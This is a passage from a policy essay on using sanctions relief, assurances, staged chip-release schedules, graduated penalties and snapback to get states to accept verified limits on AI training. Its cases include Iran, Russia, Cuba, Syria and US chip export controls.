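A reward does not protect a state from attack. Ukraine received the reactor fuel it was promised for giving up its nuclear warheads, but Russia later invaded.

Without an assurance, the reward is also worth less in the compliance condition. Suppose a government values avoiding an attack at 1,000 and puts the chance of one at 60 percent whether or not it complies. The threat therefore gives it no reason to forgo a training run worth 50. If an attack would also end the reward, then r, the chance of receiving the reward, cannot be more than 40 percent, and the coalition would have to offer a reward worth more than 125. Persuading the government that compliance would cut the chance of attack to 50 percent would add 100 to the left-hand side of the condition, which would be enough without any reward.

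Some rewards can also be evidence of the giver's intentions. Dennis and colleagues suggest that if the United States gained a dominant position in AI, it might share some benefits with rivals to reassure them that their basic economic and security interests were safe. A rival could learn something about U.S. intentions if the United States gave up an advantage it would need for an attack. It would learn much less from cheap access to a chatbot, which an aggressive government could offer as easily as a peaceful one.

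A coalition dealing with a government that fears attack should strengthen its assurances before it offers a larger reward. If a state has no reason to expect an attack, the size and reliability of the reward may determine whether it complies. But generous payments could also tempt other states to start projects in order to be paid to stop, a concern that has also come up in dealings with North Korea.

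## Why promised sanctions relief often fails to arrive

Lifting a sanction costs the coercer little money, so relief is often the first thing it offers. But the benefit may never reach the target, even if the president who promised it was sincere. One obstacle is legislative lock-in, where a legislature has written the sanctions into law and only another vote can end them. Another is overcompliance, where the government lifts the sanctions but banks and firms still refuse business that is now legal because they fear penalties.

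In both cases the target complies and still suffers. Suppose a government loses 100 under sanctions, and half of the lost trade never returns after the coalition lifts them. The government still loses 50, which is as bad for it as a 50 percent chance of full punishment after complying. In the earlier example, that chance (q = 0.5) was enough to make a government defy the coalition, even though it was almost sure that the coalition would punish it for doing so.

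### How sanctions become hard to lift

American sanctions often begin as executive orders. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president who has declared a national emergency over a foreign threat freeze assets or forbid transactions. The Treasury writes the rules and can license exceptions. The emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, and the president can revoke the order at any time. A president who promises relief can therefore deliver it alone, but the next president can restore the sanctions just as easily.

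Congress may then pass a law requiring the same sanctions. Many of these laws let the president waive the sanctions, typically for 120 or 180 days at a time, by telling Congress that a waiver serves the national interest. A waiver suspends a sanction without removing it, so the relief lasts only as long as presidents keep renewing the waiver. To end the sanction permanently, either the president must certify that the target has met the law's conditions, or Congress must repeal the law. Repeal needs a majority in the House and usually 60 of the 100 senators, the number required to end debate.

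| Measure | What the president can do alone | What ends it for good |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order under emergency powers | Revoke it at any time | Revocation |
| Jackson-Vanik amendment (1974) | Keep tariffs normal through regular waivers or reports | A vote in Congress for each country |
| Helms-Burton Act on Cuba (1996) | License exceptions | A new Cuban government that meets the law's conditions, or repeal |
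| 2017 act on Russia | Propose relief, then wait at least 30 days | Relief that Congress does not block, or repeal |

The Jackson-Vanik amendment to the Trade Act of 1974 denied normal tariff rates to communist countries that restricted emigration. Its main target was the Soviet Union, which was preventing many Jews from leaving. Russia dropped those restrictions after the Soviet collapse, and in 1994 Bill Clinton found that it fully complied. Congress nevertheless kept Russia under the amendment for another 18 years, partly because members found it useful in other disputes, including one over American poultry exports. Russia lost little money, since presidents kept its tariffs at the normal rate, but its officials regarded the amendment as an insult. Congress passed a law removing Russia from the amendment in December 2012, after Russia had joined the World Trade Organization and American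 exporters stood to miss out on its lower tariffs. The same law imposed new sanctions on Russian officials accused of human rights abuses.

The Helms-Burton Act of 1996 made relief harder still by writing the existing trade embargo on Cuba into law. Congress passed it shortly after Cuba shot down two small planes flown by an exile group. Under the Act, a president can suspend the embargo only once Cuba has a transitional government that excludes Fidel and Raúl Castro, has freed political prisoners, and has promised elections. While the Castros ruled, they could meet these conditions only by giving up power, so the embargo gave them almost no reason to make smaller concessions. Barack Obama restored diplomatic relations in 2015 and used the Treasury's licensing power to permit more travel and trade, but he could not end the embargo.

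In 2017 Congress worried that Donald Trump would be too generous to Russia. It passed the Countering America's Adversaries Through Sanctions Act by votes of 419 to 3 and 98 to 2, writing several of Obama's orders into law. A president who wants to ease the main Russia sanctions must first tell Congress, which then has 30 days, or 60 in late summer, to pass a resolution blocking the change. The president can veto the resolution. The Treasury followed this procedure in December 2018 when it proposed lifting sanctions on the aluminium producer Rusal because the oligarch Oleg Deripaska had agreed to give up control. The House voted 362 to 53 to block the relief, but opponents in the Senate won only 57 of the 60 votes they needed. Rusal got its relief in January 2019, but three more Senate votes would have made that relief much harder to secure, even though the company had done what Washington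 asked.

Statutory sanctions can end smoothly if the law includes a workable way to lift them. In July 1991, President George H. W. Bush lifted those in the Comprehensive Anti-Apartheid Act without a new vote in Congress, after finding that South Africa had met the act's five conditions. But many American states and cities kept their own sanctions until Nelson Mandela called for an end to them in 1993.

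### Why banks refuse lawful trade

Primary sanctions bind Americans and any transaction that passes through the United States. That includes most payments in dollars, because banks usually settle them in New York. Secondary sanctions apply to foreigners with no such connection. A foreign bank that deals with the target risks losing access to American banking, which few large banks could survive.

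In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas pleaded guilty to moving billions of dollars through the American financial system for clients in Sudan, Iran and Cuba. It agreed to pay almost $9 billion and lost the right to clear certain dollar payments for a year. The bank had hidden forbidden transactions for years, so its case is weak evidence of how prosecutors would treat an honest mistake, but it showed other banks how large a penalty could be.

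Suppose a European bank could earn $2 million a year by financing sales of medical equipment to a country that has just won sanctions relief. Its lawyers estimate a 1 in 1,000 chance that a buyer will turn out to be owned by someone still under sanctions and that the bank will have to pay $5 billion. The expected loss is $5 million, so the bank refuses. More careful checks might halve the risk, but the expected loss would still be $2.5 million, and the bank would also have to pay for the checks.

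A letter from the Treasury confirming that medical sales are legal would not change this much. The bank already knows they are legal, but worries that it could be wrong about a customer. Limiting the penalty would help far more. If a bank that followed an agreed procedure could lose no more than $50 million, its expected loss would fall to $50,000.

### What Iran gave and received under the 2015 deal

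Iran reached a nuclear deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China on July 14, 2015. It agreed to cut its stockpile of enriched uranium by about 98 percent, remove roughly two-thirds of its centrifuges and accept much closer inspection.

In return, the other governments promised to lift their nuclear sanctions. The United States kept its sanctions over terrorism, human rights and ballistic missiles, and its general ban on American trade with Iran. Separating the disputes allowed Iran to earn relief without settling all of them, but it later made the relief harder to use. This was because the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a military force still under sanctions, had interests in much of the Iranian economy, and a foreign bank could not easily tell which companies it owned.

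The negotiators also had to deal with Congress, where most Republicans opposed the deal. Under a law Obama signed in May 2015, Congress had 60 days to review the agreement, and he could not waive statutory sanctions during that time. Opponents could pass a resolution of disapproval, which Obama could veto. That September they won 58 votes in the Senate, two short of the 60 needed to end debate on the resolution. The deal therefore survived with the support of 42 senators, whereas a treaty would have needed 67.

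Those 42 senators could stop Congress from blocking the deal but could not repeal the sanctions laws. Obama therefore waived the laws for months at a time, and the deal put off any request for repeal until October 2023. In December 2016 Congress renewed one of the main laws, the Iran Sanctions Act, for ten years, and no senator voted against it.

On January 16, 2016, inspectors confirmed that Iran had taken the first steps to limit its nuclear program, and sanctions relief began. The European Union ended its embargo on Iranian oil. The United States revoked several executive orders, stopped applying its nuclear-related secondary sanctions and removed more than 400 names from its sanctions lists. Iranian banks regained access to SWIFT, the network that banks use to send each other payment instructions.

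Trade recovered quickly where it did not depend on the largest banks. Iran's oil exports roughly doubled within a year. Its trade with the European Union rose from about €8 billion in 2015 to about €21 billion in 2017. Smaller European banks handled some of the payments, and in September 2017 Oberbank, a regional Austrian bank, agreed to finance exports to Iran.

Large banks stayed out of Iran. In April 2016 the governor of Iran's central bank, Valiollah Seif, complained that his country had gained "almost nothing" from the deal. The following month John Kerry, the US secretary of state, met European bankers in London and told them they were free to do legitimate business with Iran. Stuart Levey, the chief legal officer of HSBC, replied in the *Wall Street Journal* that his bank had no intention of doing so. He pointed out that the US government was urging European banks to do business that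 it still barred American banks from doing. Levey knew the risks well from running the US Treasury's sanctions campaign against Iran until 2011.

Officials kept trying to reassure banks and businesses. In May 2016 the United States and its European partners issued a joint statement promising not to stand in the way of permitted business. In October the Treasury explained that foreign banks could handle dollar payments involving Iran as long as no American bank took part, and that they did not have to investigate their customers' customers. None of this limited what a bank might have to pay if it made a mistake, or bound the next administration.

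Large projects suffered most because they needed years of finance. Iran Air ordered 100 aircraft from Airbus and 80 from Boeing in December 2016, but received only three before the United States withdrew from the nuclear deal. The French oil company Total signed a gas contract in 2017 and left the following year, citing American banks' involvement in more than 90 percent of its financing operations.

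Trump announced the withdrawal on May 8, 2018, although inspectors had repeatedly found Iran within the deal's limits. Making the sanctions relief permanent would have required Congress, but he could end it alone by letting the waivers lapse and restoring the old orders. Sanctions returned in August and November. European governments forbade their companies to obey the American sanctions, but most large ones left Iran anyway. INSTEX, a special European payments company, completed one transaction before its owners closed it in 2023.

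The abstract of Pauly's 2024 article, *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't*, presents the Iranian nuclear negotiations as a demonstration of the logic and effectiveness of assurances. That is a reasonable claim about how the negotiators got Iran to sign. Iran also kept to the main nuclear limits for more than three years on partial relief, and began to exceed them only in mid-2019, a year after the American withdrawal. The banks' disappointing response was therefore not enough to make Iran abandon the deal, but it left Iran with less to lose when it began to breach the limits and gave its hardliners an argument against signing another agreement.

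### Syria since the fall of Assad

The Caesar Act threatened sanctions on foreigners who did business with Bashar al-Assad's government. Rebels overthrew Assad on December 8, 2024, but about two weeks later a new law extended the act until the end of 2029. Congressional negotiators had settled the new law's text just before he fell.

Trump promised in May 2025 to lift the sanctions on Syria. Within days the administration waived the Caesar Act for 180 days and permitted most transactions. On June 30 Trump revoked the six executive orders behind the main sanctions programme, and the Treasury removed more than 500 names from its sanctions list. The Commerce Department loosened its export rules in September. Supporters of repealing the Caesar Act argued that investors would not commit to long projects based on a six-month waiver. Congress repealed the act in the annual defence law that Trump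 signed on December 18, 2025.

Seven months is short compared with the 18 years Russia waited. But Syria won relief because its government had fallen and Saudi Arabia and Turkey lobbied for the new one. Congress might be less helpful to a government that obeyed a demand and stayed in power. Congress also required the president to report for four years on matters such as Syria's treatment of minorities and its action against the Islamic State group. If two reports in a row are unfavourable, the president may consider new sanctions on individuals, so investors in 2026 still had reason to worry about sanctions.

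Banks have been slower than governments. In June 2025 Syria's central bank announced the country's first direct SWIFT transfer since the civil war began, and in November it exchanged messages with the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. But SWIFT only carries instructions. To move money abroad, a Syrian bank also needs a foreign bank willing to hold an account for it, and few large Western banks had agreed to do this by the time of the repeal. Banks had reason to hesitate because Syria was still on the American list of state sponsors of terrorism, where it had been since 1979, and on an international watchlist of countries with weak controls on money laundering.

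### Which chip controls are law

The American limits on selling AI chips to China are Commerce Department rules. Congress gave the department its authority in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, but as of early December 2026 no statute fixed the limits, so the administration has been able to change them quickly. *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam 2026) describes how the administration banned sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and reversed the decision a few months later. That December, it announced that it would permit sales of the much more powerful H200. Under a rule published in January 2026, officials were to consider H200 applications case by case instead of refusing them by default. The rule also capped shipments to China at half of each chip's American sales.

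The administration can tighten the rules just as fast. In November 2026, the Commerce Department's export control bureau (BIS, 2026) announced a rule on Chinese companies that remotely use advanced chips in other countries' data centres. The Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it took effect on November 19, the day it was published. It also added licence requirements for chip exports to five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore.

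Congress has tried since 2025 to put more of this into law. The GAIN AI Act would have made chipmakers serve American customers before selling to China. The Senate passed it as part of a defence bill, but negotiators dropped it from the final version after the White House and Nvidia lobbied against it. The AI OVERWATCH Act would forbid sales of the most powerful chips and let Congress review sales of weaker ones. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it 42 to 2 in January 2026.

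That act is now close to becoming law. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) reported on December 8, in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, that the annual defence bill contained three chip measures and that the House could vote on the bill that week. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) identifies the measures as the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act.

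| Subject | Position in early December 2026 | What the defence bill would do |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's Blackwell chips | Commerce rules keep them from China | Ban sales to China by statute for 18 months |
| H200 and similar chips | Commerce rules allow sales case by case | Give Congress 30 days to block a licence |
| Remote use by Chinese firms | A Commerce rule in force since November 19 | Require Commerce to keep a licence requirement |
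| Location of exported chips | No general statutory duty to track them | Require businesses to track them |
| Chipmaking equipment | Commerce rules and allies' own controls | Press allies to restrict more sales and servicing |

If the bill passes, a president who offered China Blackwell chips in return for a ceiling on training could not deliver any for 18 months without another vote. An offer of H200s would be easier to keep, because the 30-day review copies the procedure for major arms sales, under which a resolution to block a sale must survive a presidential veto. Khawam counts about 300 such resolutions since the 1970s, and none has stopped a sale.

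The informal part of that procedure is a bigger obstacle. The State Department consults the relevant committees before it formally notifies Congress of an arms sale, and it generally waits if a committee's chair or senior opposition member objects. If the same custom developed for chip exports, one legislator could hold up a shipment that China had already earned by shutting down a training run.

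An 18-month ban is also much milder than the Cuban embargo, which has no end date, but Congress can extend a temporary measure, as it did with the Caesar Act. Export controls can also last for years once Congress takes them over. Fears about technology reaching China led Congress to pass a 1998 law that moved commercial satellites to the stricter export control list that covers weapons. Congress did not let the president move them back until 2013, and even then it kept the restrictions on China.

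### Permitted chip sales that did not go ahead

Permission to sell H200s has so far produced few sales. *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* (Stan, 2026) reported the first shipments in late August, about seven months after the January rule. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25. In November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping them and had no current plans to resume (Reuters, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026).

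This could be overcompliance. Kress did not give a reason, but her predecessor, Jensen Huang, had resigned the week before amid allegations about his personal ties to China, and those allegations drew Congress's attention to the company's business there. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) quotes the company's new chair, Harvey Jones, as saying that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace". A company in that position might well give up a lawful sale to avoid a political fight.

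Nvidia may also have had few sales left to make. Reuters reported that around 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval to import them. Several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each. *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (Technopolis News, 2026) cites the Georgetown researcher Jacob Feldgoise, who thinks Beijing would rather build up demand for Chinese chips than keep relying on better American ones. Others regard the refusal as a bargaining tactic. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations took this view in Khawam's March piece, because Chinese firms are badly short of computing power.

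Chinese buyers therefore stayed away mostly because their own government held them back. This is a different problem from the one that kept European banks out of Iran, but both may come from doubt that relief will last. According to Khawam, Beijing worries, among other things, that buying American chips would deepen its dependence on suppliers Washington has already shown it will cut off. A government that expects relief to be temporary has reason to refuse it, or at least to avoid relying on it for anything important. Offering more chips would not resolve doubts about how long the supply will last.

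Overcompliance could be worse for chips than it was for banking. Iran could turn to small banks with little business in America, but only a few companies design advanced AI chips, and most of them depend on one Taiwanese manufacturer. If Nvidia decided that selling to a newly compliant country was not worth the trouble, that country would lose most of the relief. The November rule creates a similar risk for cloud computing. It requires a licence when a data centre provides "significant" computing power to Chinese companies, and an operator in Malaysia that was unsure what counted as significant might turn away every Chinese customer.

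The exporting states could reduce this danger by agreeing on a procedure for checking buyers and by protecting any seller that followed it. They could also arrange a first sale before announcing the relief, so that the target would have evidence that companies were willing to sell.

### The argument that lock-in strengthens threats

Supporters of legislation can reply that the flexibility of agency rules is a weakness. China won access to the H200 without accepting any limit on its AI development. If Beijing expects the next round of lobbying or trade talks to loosen the controls again, it has little reason to make concessions in exchange for relief. A statute would make it harder for a president to loosen the controls without getting a concession in return, so p, the chance of punishment after defiance, would rise.

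Iran offers some support for this. In December 2011 the Senate voted 100 to 0, over the Obama administration's objections, for sanctions on foreign banks that dealt with Iran's central bank. These sanctions and the European embargo cut Iran's oil exports by more than half, and serious negotiations followed. The pressure was probably not the only reason, since the United States had also begun to accept that Iran would keep some enrichment. The 2011 law was also far from locking in the sanctions, because it let the president waive them and exempt countries that were reducing their purchases of Iranian oil. The later deal relied on that waiver.

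A law's effect on a target depends on how much it changes the chance of sanctions if the target defies and if it complies. Suppose again that a government would lose 100 if it were cut off from chips and 50 if it stopped its training run. Under agency rules, it puts the chance of losing the chips at 0.7 if it defies the demand and 0.3 if it complies. Complying would reduce its expected loss from sanctions by only 40, so it defies. A statute with no clear way to end the controls might raise the two chances to 0.95 and 0.6, and complying would then reduce the expected loss by only 35. If the statute ended the controls once inspectors had certified compliance, the second chance might stay at 0.3. The reduction would then be 65, enough to make the government comply.

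China already cannot lawfully buy Blackwell chips, so the legislation would add to the threat only to the extent that Beijing expects Washington to allow sales without a concession from China. After 2025 that expectation is reasonable, so the bill's supporters have a point. But the ban, as reported, would last for a fixed time whatever China does. Adding a clause that ended the ban early for a country that had accepted a verified limit would preserve most of the pressure and let a president promise something in return. Congress would have to agree in advance to accept the inspectors' findings, and after the Iran deal many members would be reluctant to do that.

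## Writing a schedule of relief and graduated penalties

Even if Congress agreed in advance to end a chip ban once inspectors certified compliance, one side would still have to act first. The state could stop its training runs and never receive the chips, or exporters could ship the chips and the state could keep training. A schedule divides the bargain into steps, so that neither side has to trust the other with much at once.

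### Why small steps help

Suppose two sides each have to give up something worth 100 to them and 150 to the other. If they do it in one step, whoever goes first could lose 100. If they divide it into ten equal steps, whoever goes first risks only 10 at a time.

The side that goes second can always save 10 by giving nothing back. But that ends the exchange, and each remaining step would have brought it a profit of 5. With nine steps left, it would give up 45 to save 10. Schelling recommended dividing promises this way in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960).

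The exchange is most vulnerable to cheating near its end. With one step left after the current one, a second mover that cheats saves 10 and gives up only 5, and at the last step it gives up nothing. If both sides expect the last step to fail, the one before it becomes the last, and the failure can spread back through the whole exchange. One remedy is to make each step smaller than the one before. In this example, cheating is never worthwhile if each step is no more than a third of what remains. After five steps of a third, about 13 of the original 100 is left, which a deposit could cover. It also helps if the two sides expect to need each other for something else afterwards.

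Iran and six world powers proceeded in small steps under their interim nuclear deal of November 2013. Iran received $4.2 billion of its frozen oil money in eight instalments over six months, two of which depended on its progress in diluting its most highly enriched uranium. The arrangement held, with extensions, until the final deal in July 2015. But the sums were small compared with the sanctions that remained, so both sides still had a lot to gain by continuing.

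Some concessions, such as revealing a data centre's location, are hard to divide into stages and cannot be undone. Such a step should come with a larger deposit, or after the other side has made an irreversible concession of its own.

### Osgood's proposal for starting without an agreement

A schedule requires two governments that are willing to negotiate one. In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way for one side to begin alone, which he called graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction (GRIT). That side would announce a series of small conciliatory steps and carry them out on time, whether or not the other side had promised anything. It would invite the other side to respond in kind, and would take larger steps if the other side did. No step should weaken the first side's ability to defend itself. If the other side tried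 to exploit its restraint, the first side would make a limited response and then return to the plan.

The best-known example began on June 10, 1963, when Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Khrushchev welcomed the speech and said he was halting production of strategic bombers. That August, the two countries and Britain signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni later called this "the Kennedy experiment". But the three governments had already agreed to hold test-ban talks in Moscow, and the Soviet Union may have wanted fewer bombers anyway.

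In September 1991 George H. W. Bush announced that he was withdrawing most American short-range nuclear weapons from ships and foreign bases, and Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar cuts eight days later. Gorbachev had earlier moved first himself, halting Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985 and repeatedly extending the halt, but the United States kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed its tests in February 1987.

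In laboratory games, Svenn Lindskold and other psychologists found that announcing conciliatory moves and then making them generally drew more cooperation. The players were mostly students with little at stake. The evidence overall suggests that a first gesture can speed up a bargain both sides already want, but is unlikely to make an unwilling side want one. For example, an exporting state might release one small batch of chips to open talks on a schedule, but the gesture would be unlikely to persuade a government determined to keep training.

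### Penalties that leave a reason to stop

A schedule also has to set penalties for breaches. Threatening the maximum penalty for every breach removes the reason to stop at a small one. Suppose a state would lose 100 for any violation and has already missed a reporting deadline. A forbidden training run worth 50 would now add nothing to its penalty, so the state would gain by going ahead. If the penalty for the late report were only 5, and the run carried an 80 percent chance of losing a further 100, the run would add 80 to the state's expected losses. That is more than the 50 it would gain, so it would do better to stop. The economist George Stigler called this effect marginal deterrence.

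Enforcers may also be unwilling to impose a huge penalty for filing a form late. A state that expects this will assume it can commit small breaches without penalty.

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed an enforcement pyramid for regulating companies, with persuasion at the bottom, then warnings, fines and criminal penalties, and the loss of a firm's licence at the top. A regulator starts at the bottom, moves up if the firm does not cooperate and moves back down when it does. They argued that most cases would stay near the bottom because firms knew about the penalties at the top. The idea transfers imperfectly to states, since no regulator can impose a penalty on a great power comparable to revoking a firm's licence. A state could also exploit the leniency at the bottom by committing a series of small breaches, so repeated breaches should move it up the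 pyramid faster.

The Montreal Protocol applies similar principles to governments. A country that expects to miss a target can report itself, and other members or the treaty's secretariat can raise a case. A committee of ten governments looks for an amicable solution and makes recommendations to the full membership. The members can then offer technical and financial help, issue a caution, or suspend some of the country's rights under the treaty.

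In 1995 Russia admitted that it could not stop making ozone-depleting chemicals on time. The members of the Montreal Protocol restricted its exports of those chemicals, over its objections, and tied international funding to its progress. Russia stopped producing the main ones, chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), at the end of 2000, almost five years late. That delay was tolerable because the ozone layer recovers over decades. It would be far too long for an AI agreement, but a procedure that lets a government admit a problem early without immediate punishment would still be useful.

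A cure period gives a state a fixed time to correct a breach before a penalty applies. It suits honest mistakes, which are likely when officials are counting tens of thousands of chips. Penalties should also decrease once the state complies again. Otherwise p and q are equal for a state that has already broken a rule, and it has no reason to resume compliance.

### How snapback works

Snapback is a rule under which lifted sanctions return automatically unless there is a decision to stop them. The best-known version is in UN Security Council Resolution 2231, which endorsed the Iran nuclear deal in July 2015. Normally, Russia or China could have vetoed any return of UN sanctions. The resolution avoided this by having the Council vote on whether to keep the sanctions lifted instead of whether to restore them (United Nations, *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint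 Comprehensive Agreement*, 2015).

Any state taking part in the deal could notify the Council of what it believed was "significant non-performance". The Council then had 30 days to vote on a resolution to continue the relief. If no member had proposed one within ten days, the Council's president had to do so. Unless the Council adopted such a resolution, six earlier resolutions would apply again from midnight after the thirtieth day. The United States, Britain or France could therefore bring back every UN sanction on its own, by sending a notice and vetoing the resolution to continue the relief.

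The 30 days also served as a cure period, because the state that had complained, but not the inspectors, could end the countdown by telling the Council that the problem was solved.

The United States tried to use snapback in August 2020, two years after it left the deal. Thirteen of the Council's 15 members rejected its claim that it still counted as a participant, and the attempt failed.

Britain, France and Germany, which had stayed in the deal, gave notice on August 28, 2025. According to Security Council Report's *Vote on a Draft Resolution to Delay the “Snapback” of UN Sanctions* (2025), they cited a stockpile of enriched uranium more than 40 times the agreed limit and the loss of inspectors' access. They had offered to extend the deadline for using snapback if Iran restored access, accounted for its most highly enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States, but they said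 Iran had not engaged with the offer.

China, Iran and Russia called the notice "null and void". They argued that the Europeans had lost the right to use snapback by siding with the United States after it left the deal, keeping some of their own sanctions and skipping parts of the deal's dispute procedure. On September 19 only four members voted to continue the relief, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*. A week later a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month extension also got four votes, with nine against. Both fell short of the nine votes they needed, so no one had to veto them. Voting on whether to continue the relief, instead of whether to restore the sanctions, still decided the outcome, because Russia and China could have vetoed a resolution to restore them.

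### What snapback gives the coercer and costs the target

Because snapback could restore UN sanctions despite a Russian veto, the states imposing them could lift them in 2016 without worrying that the relief would become permanent. A coalition that can recover its leverage can offer relief earlier with less risk, which also benefits the target.

Not every government applied the sanctions after they were formally restored. Russia and China hold that all UN sanctions on Iran ended on October 18, 2025, the original expiry date of Resolution 2231. Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) describes how they blocked the work of the sanctions committee, which operates by consensus, and rejected candidates for its panel of experts. Massoud (2026), in *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*, reported that they still opposed reviving the committee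 after the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Council in September 2026. Resolution 2231 had protected the return of the sanctions from a veto, but that protection did not cover the panel meant to monitor them. A week later, Russia and China vetoed an extension of the panel's mandate, as Nichols (2026) reported in *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*.

For the target, the mechanism raises q. One government could bring back all the sanctions on its own judgement, without a finding by inspectors, and the resolution provided no equally quick way to lift them. Arab News' *UN sanctions loom over US-Iran peace deal* (2026) pointed out that lifting them would now take rare unity in the Council. Any permanent member could still block this even if Iran gave up its whole stockpile.

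Snapback was also a poor tool for correcting a breach while preserving the deal. The resolution records Iran's statement that it would treat the return of sanctions as grounds to stop honoring its commitments, and after sanctions returned, Iran moved to suspend its new inspection arrangement with the IAEA. The expiry date made matters worse because the Europeans would have lost the mechanism on October 18, which gave them a reason to use it while talks were still going on.

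Investors also have to weigh the chance that sanctions will return. Suppose a factory needs eight years to pay for itself, and its owners see a 10 percent chance each year that sanctions will return. The chance of getting through all eight years is only 43 percent. If sanctions could return only after inspectors had found a serious breach, and that cut the yearly chance to 3 percent, the chance of getting through would rise to 78 percent. Resolution 2231 protected existing contracts from retroactive sanctions, but only if they were consistent with the old resolutions as well as the new one. This gave little protection to a company whose project the old sanctions had forbidden. American national sanctions did more to keep large investors out of Iran than the risk that UN sanctions would return.

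An AI agreement could keep the reversed vote, but a finding by inspectors would start the countdown, and only the penalties lifted in exchange for the broken promise would return. Those penalties would end automatically once inspectors certified that the state had fixed the breach. Members would also appoint the monitors at the outset, for a term that no single government could cut short.

### An illustrative schedule for a training cap

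The schedule below is illustrative, with invented dates and costs. A state has three training projects above the ceiling, and exporters are withholding 96,000 chips it has already paid for. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, at about $500,000 in 2025. At that price, the withheld chips are worth about $3 billion. At the start, a third country takes custody of all the chips and agrees to release a batch each time inspectors certify a stage. Released chips go to monitored data centres.

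The draft agreement would cap runs at 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. It would also prohibit anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored site.

| Stage | What the state does | Check that ends the stage | Chips released | Left in escrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. January to March 2028 | Declares all its chips and large data centres | Inspectors compare the list with sales, customs and electricity records | 6,400 ($200 million) | $2,800 million |
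| 2. April to June 2028 | Moves its chips to monitored sites | Inspectors count and seal them | 12,800 ($400 million) | $2,400 million |
| 3. July to September 2028 | Stops all three projects | Inspectors examine logs and interview engineers | 32,000 ($1,000 million) | $1,400 million |
| 4. October 2028 to September 2029 | Stays below the ceiling for a year | Inspectors find no breach in regular and surprise visits | 44,800 ($1,400 million) | Nothing |

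The checks rely mostly on people because the technical alternatives are not ready. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to verify compliance. Three depend on personnel and could provide some assurance with relatively little preparation. These are whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. The other three use features built into chips or devices attached to chips, and a determined state could probably get round these methods until researchers improve them. The paper also separates checking declared chips from searching for hidden ones, so the search that begins in stage 1 has to continue throughout.

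Suppose the four stages cost the state $100 million, $300 million, $1,200 million and $600 million in money and progress that it cannot recover. The state is most exposed just before each release, when it has done its part and the coalition could press the third country to freeze the remaining chips. It would then lose everything it has spent, minus the value of the chips it has received. The coalition is most exposed just after a release, when the state could expel the inspectors and use the chips as it liked. The table values those chips at their price, although the danger they pose could be greater.

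| Stage | State's loss if the coalition quits | Coalition's loss if the state quits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 million | $200 million |
| 2 | $200 million | $600 million |
| 3 | $1,000 million | $1,600 million |
| 4 | $600 million | $3,000 million |

The coalition faces the largest loss, at the end of stage 4, when it has released everything. Its largest loss would fall to $1,600 million if the last 44,800 chips stayed in the third country permanently and the state used them remotely, with its access renewed each month. The state would then receive its reward monthly. If the chips have two years of useful life, a month's use is worth about $58 million, slightly more than the $50 million a month that stage 4 costs the state. The schedule would also no longer end with a release that leaves neither side with anything to lose.

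The state's largest loss, $1,000 million, comes from stopping three projects before receiving anything for them. It could instead stop one a month, at a cost of $400 million each, and receive chips worth $400 million after the first, $400 million after the second and $200 million after the third. Its net loss would then never exceed $200 million. However, the last project would run almost three months longer, so the most dangerous one should stop first.

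Reducing the coalition's risk below $1,600 million would be harder. If the stage 3 chips also stayed abroad, the coalition would risk only $600 million, but the state's largest loss would rise from $200 million to about $950 million, because a few weeks of remote use is worth much less than the chips. It seems fairer for the coalition to carry the larger risk, since it can still restore sanctions and the state has no comparable way to retaliate. Chips that can enforce limits on their own use don't exist yet, but they would lower the coalition's risk without raising the state's.

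### Matching the response to the breach

How quickly penalties take effect matters as much as how severe they are. If an H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training, 16 of them would need about five years to reach the training compute ceiling, but a hidden cluster of 1,000 would need only 29 days. A 30-day cure period like the one in Resolution 2231 would therefore give the cluster enough time to reach the ceiling before penalties began.

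| Breach | Time to fix it | Immediate response | What restores the relief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late report | 30 days | Inspectors offer help, and the next release slips by a day for each day of delay | The report arrives |
| Undeclared cluster | Five days to admit inspectors and seal the chips | All releases stop, and the state forfeits two chips in escrow for each one it hid | 90 days with no further discoveries |
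| Prohibited training run | 48 hours to stop and let inspectors secure the model | Releases and remote use stop, and export controls return | The state repeats stage 3 |

A state that refuses access to a suspected cluster would face the same response as a state that conducts a prohibited run. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement can make refusal to cooperate a breach in its own right, so that inspectors don't have to prove what is inside a building they cannot enter.

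Even after a prohibited run, the state could still earn the chips left in escrow. Confiscating them all at once would leave it with less reason to stop the run and hand over the model. The two-for-one forfeit is a compromise. If a state could lose only the chips it had hidden, hiding them would be worth trying, but a much larger forfeit might discourage it from admitting to other hidden chips. All of this depends on finding the run before the state has copied a finished model.

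### Signs that a schedule is failing

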